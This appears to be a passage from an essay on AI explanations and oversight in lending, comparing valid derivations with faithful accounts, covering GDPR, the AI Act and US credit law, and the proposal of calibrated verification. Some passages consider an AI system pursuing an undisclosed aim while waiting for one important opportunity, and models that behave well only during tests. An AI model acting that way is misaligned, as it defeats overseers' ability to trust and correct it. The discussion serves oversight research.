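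By this standard, the value of A's derivation depends on what the officer wants to verify. It lets the officer confirm in a minute that R1 covers A, much as the highlighted path does for the maze, but it barely helps the officer verify that A will repay. Tax rules determine the right amount, so confirming that they apply nearly confirms the answer, whereas lending rules are only an approximate guide to whether an applicant will repay.

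Derivations are still useful, most of all to people who know something the system doesn't. If an officer has just read that A's employer is closing, A's derivation shows, as a bare prediction wouldn't, that the approval depends on A's income and that the news therefore matters.

The third premise also allows a derivation to help by showing whether the system reached its answer properly. Only a faithful derivation can do this, and people are poor judges of faithfulness. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning traces. Those traces may not show how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer either, but the other model's arguments played no part in producing that answer.

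Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for judging a single answer, but say it may matter to people who want to debug a system or predict how it will behave in new cases.

### Who decides the withheld cases

Handing over the withheld cases reduces errors only if the people who decide them are right more often than the system would have been. The officers who check derivations may also have to decide the cases without one, and their time is limited. Suppose a full assessment takes half an hour and a careful check takes five minutes. With 100 applications a day and 60% coverage, the 40 withheld cases take 20 hours and the 60 checks take 5. A lender with only two officers would have to rush assessments, skip checks or do both.

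However, an officer who sees no proposal can't defer to one. Fok and Weld report that explanations can anchor people who see them before forming their own view. For B, the lender could hide the network's 93% until the officer has decided, and then compare the two. The lender would also learn from the withheld cases which rules it lacks.

### Four goals of oversight

How much a valid derivation contributes depends on what the overseers want to achieve.

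To catch wrong answers, it is usually enough to require a valid justification, provided that the rules are good and someone can check the premises. If A's payslip confirms the income and R1 reliably identifies people who repay, the approval is sound even if the network proposed it because of A's postcode. A faithful account of why the network proposed it would add little, because a network can reach a right answer for a bad reason.

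People who want to contest a decision need more. If the lender declines C under R3, a valid derivation lets C object that the debt figure is out of date or that 45% is an unreasonable limit. But C can't learn from it what would change the result. C might pay off the debts and apply again, and the network might still withhold its approval because of the postcode. C needs a faithful derivation to know what to change, or to object that the lender used information it had no right to use. B has no derivation to contest.

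A valid derivation is not enough to find discrimination, as the case of A and A's neighbour shows. A faithful derivation would disclose the postcode, but the reader would still have to know which groups live there. A less familiar feature, such as the time of day someone applies, might stand in for ethnicity or age without anyone noticing. The lender has to compare how it treats similar people across many files, including those whose answers it withheld. This comparison can reveal discrimination even when nobody can explain the network.

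An undisclosed aim is the hardest to detect. The system choosing among 20 permitted suppliers can validly justify any of them, so its derivation doesn't reveal why it chose one over the others. Comparing many choices may reveal a pattern, but a system that waits for one important opportunity would leave none. In that case, overseers need faithful evidence about how the system chooses, or they must take the choice away from it, for example by drawing the supplier at random.

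### Whether a later justification satisfies the law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether this is a right to an explanation. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the lender can describe its procedure after the decision, but the description has to match what the system did. In the lender's second system, a letter that cites only R1 would probably not meet this requirement, because it leaves out the network that proposed the approval.

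Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A justification written afterwards might cover the main elements, but it would misdescribe the system's role if it presented R1 as the network's reason.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The regulation's official commentary says these must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) report in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that a 2022 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular applied this duty equally to complex and black-box algorithms. The bureau later withdrew the circular as guidance, but this did not repeal the regulation. If the network proposes to decline C mainly because of a postcode and the lender's notice mentions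 only C's debts, the derivation is valid but the notice omits what may be the principal reason. B presumably gets no such notice while an officer is still considering the file, because nobody has refused the loan yet.

American administrative law also limits when an agency can supply its grounds for a decision. Babic and Cohen cite the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery*, under which a court may uphold an agency's action only on grounds the agency relied on when it acted. Suppose a benefits agency's software refuses a claim for one reason, and the agency's lawyers later validly derive the same refusal from another rule. A court could not uphold the original decision on the new derivation, though the agency might be able to decide the claim again.

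None of these laws forbids a lender from writing the explanation after the decision. Their wording differs, but a plausible explanation that misstates how the lender decided would be risky under all of them.

### Simple models or human justifications

Babic and Cohen oppose legal duties that lenders could meet by adding explanations to a black box. They argue that such explanations are not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact. The popular method LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the black box's behaviour around a single applicant. The next applicant gets a different weighted sum, because a straight line can follow a curve near one point but not everywhere. An applicant who plans around their explanation may later find that it no longer holds. Babic and Cohen also argue that we need to know the actual reasons for a decision before we can blame or praise anyone for it.

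They prefer models simple enough to read, and accept that these are sometimes less accurate. For the lender, this would mean choosing the first version of its system. Their objections apply less strongly to abductive explanations, which come with a guarantee about the model's output, but the same output can also have more than one such explanation.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that a black box can be trustworthy without any explanation if it is reliable and people can justify its decisions. They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. They argue that explanations added to a black box are meant to give motivating reasons but fail to do so. Justifications give only normative reasons, so it doesn't matter that people write them after the decision.

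They give two examples to show that trust and understanding don't always go together. Doctors trust paracetamol because it has passed extensive testing, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. The second example is a hypothetical program for allocating donated organs that is simple and fair, except that it penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand this program, and would trust it less as a result.

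They also compare the task to the work of an American appeals court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what moved the judge. But they concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This exception matters for the lender, because a reviewer with grounds to suspect that the network favours certain postcodes is in a similar position to a court that has heard about a bribe. *Chenery* also shows that American courts treat agencies differently from trial judges.

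Babic and colleagues could reply that reviewers should look at the pattern of outcomes as well as single decisions. In one of their examples, a program that ranks patients for organs puts 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of 50 healthier Black patients in their twenties. They think this would be very hard to justify, however the program works. Checking the lender's files in the same way would reveal the unequal treatment of A and A's neighbour, but not an aim that has yet to affect any outcome.

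A justification in their sense also requires more than a derivation. A derivation shows that R1 permits A's loan, but a justification would have to defend R1 itself, including the threshold of 40,000 and its effects on different groups. They think people should do this moral reasoning and are sceptical of automating it, because data about what most people prefer can't settle what is right. They value the duty to justify partly because it checks the power of decision-makers and makes a society stop and think. They acknowledge that people can give false justifications, but even a false one is a statement that others can challenge.

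### Approval based on outside checks

Konrad and colleagues want to ask whether an institution may use a system for a particular task, instead of judging single answers. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for making approval depend mainly on understanding how a system works inside. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without understanding how the surgeon's brain makes decisions. It relies on training, exams, supervision and records of results, and it can withdraw permission.

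In their alternative, *calibrated verification*, approval applies to one use and has six requirements. The use has a defined scope, outsiders can check the outputs, somebody monitors performance after release, a named party is responsible, affected people can appeal, and there are conditions for withdrawing approval. If each requirement i gets a score vᵢ of 1 when it is met and 0 when it is not, the overall score is

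min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆).

A single failure therefore blocks approval. Requiring derivations would help the lender with outside checks and appeals, but it would not help detect that R1 has gone out of date, so a lender with flawless derivations and no record of repayments would fail.

The paper rates American credit regulation as strong on scope, responsibility and appeals but weak on monitoring. Medicine has a similar gap. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found documents describing a prospective study of performance after release for only 62. They also argue that understanding a system is not enough to control it. One clinical study they cite found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect signs of a hazard inside a model and how well the model's output reflected them.

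One objection is that a surgeon is a poor comparison for an AI system that might behave well only during tests. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as good as people at telling test conversations from real ones. They accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, but would require such evidence only where nothing else is reliable. That answer works only if someone can recognise in advance which uses carry this risk.

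Another question in their proposal is how accurate the human evaluators are, and whether they remain accurate as models approach the evaluators' level of ability. The lender could test this by planting false premises in a sample of files, such as incomes that don't match the payslips, and giving some officers the derivations and others only the proposed answers. If both groups catch the same number of planted errors and take equally long, the derivations are not helping the officers catch that kind of mistake.
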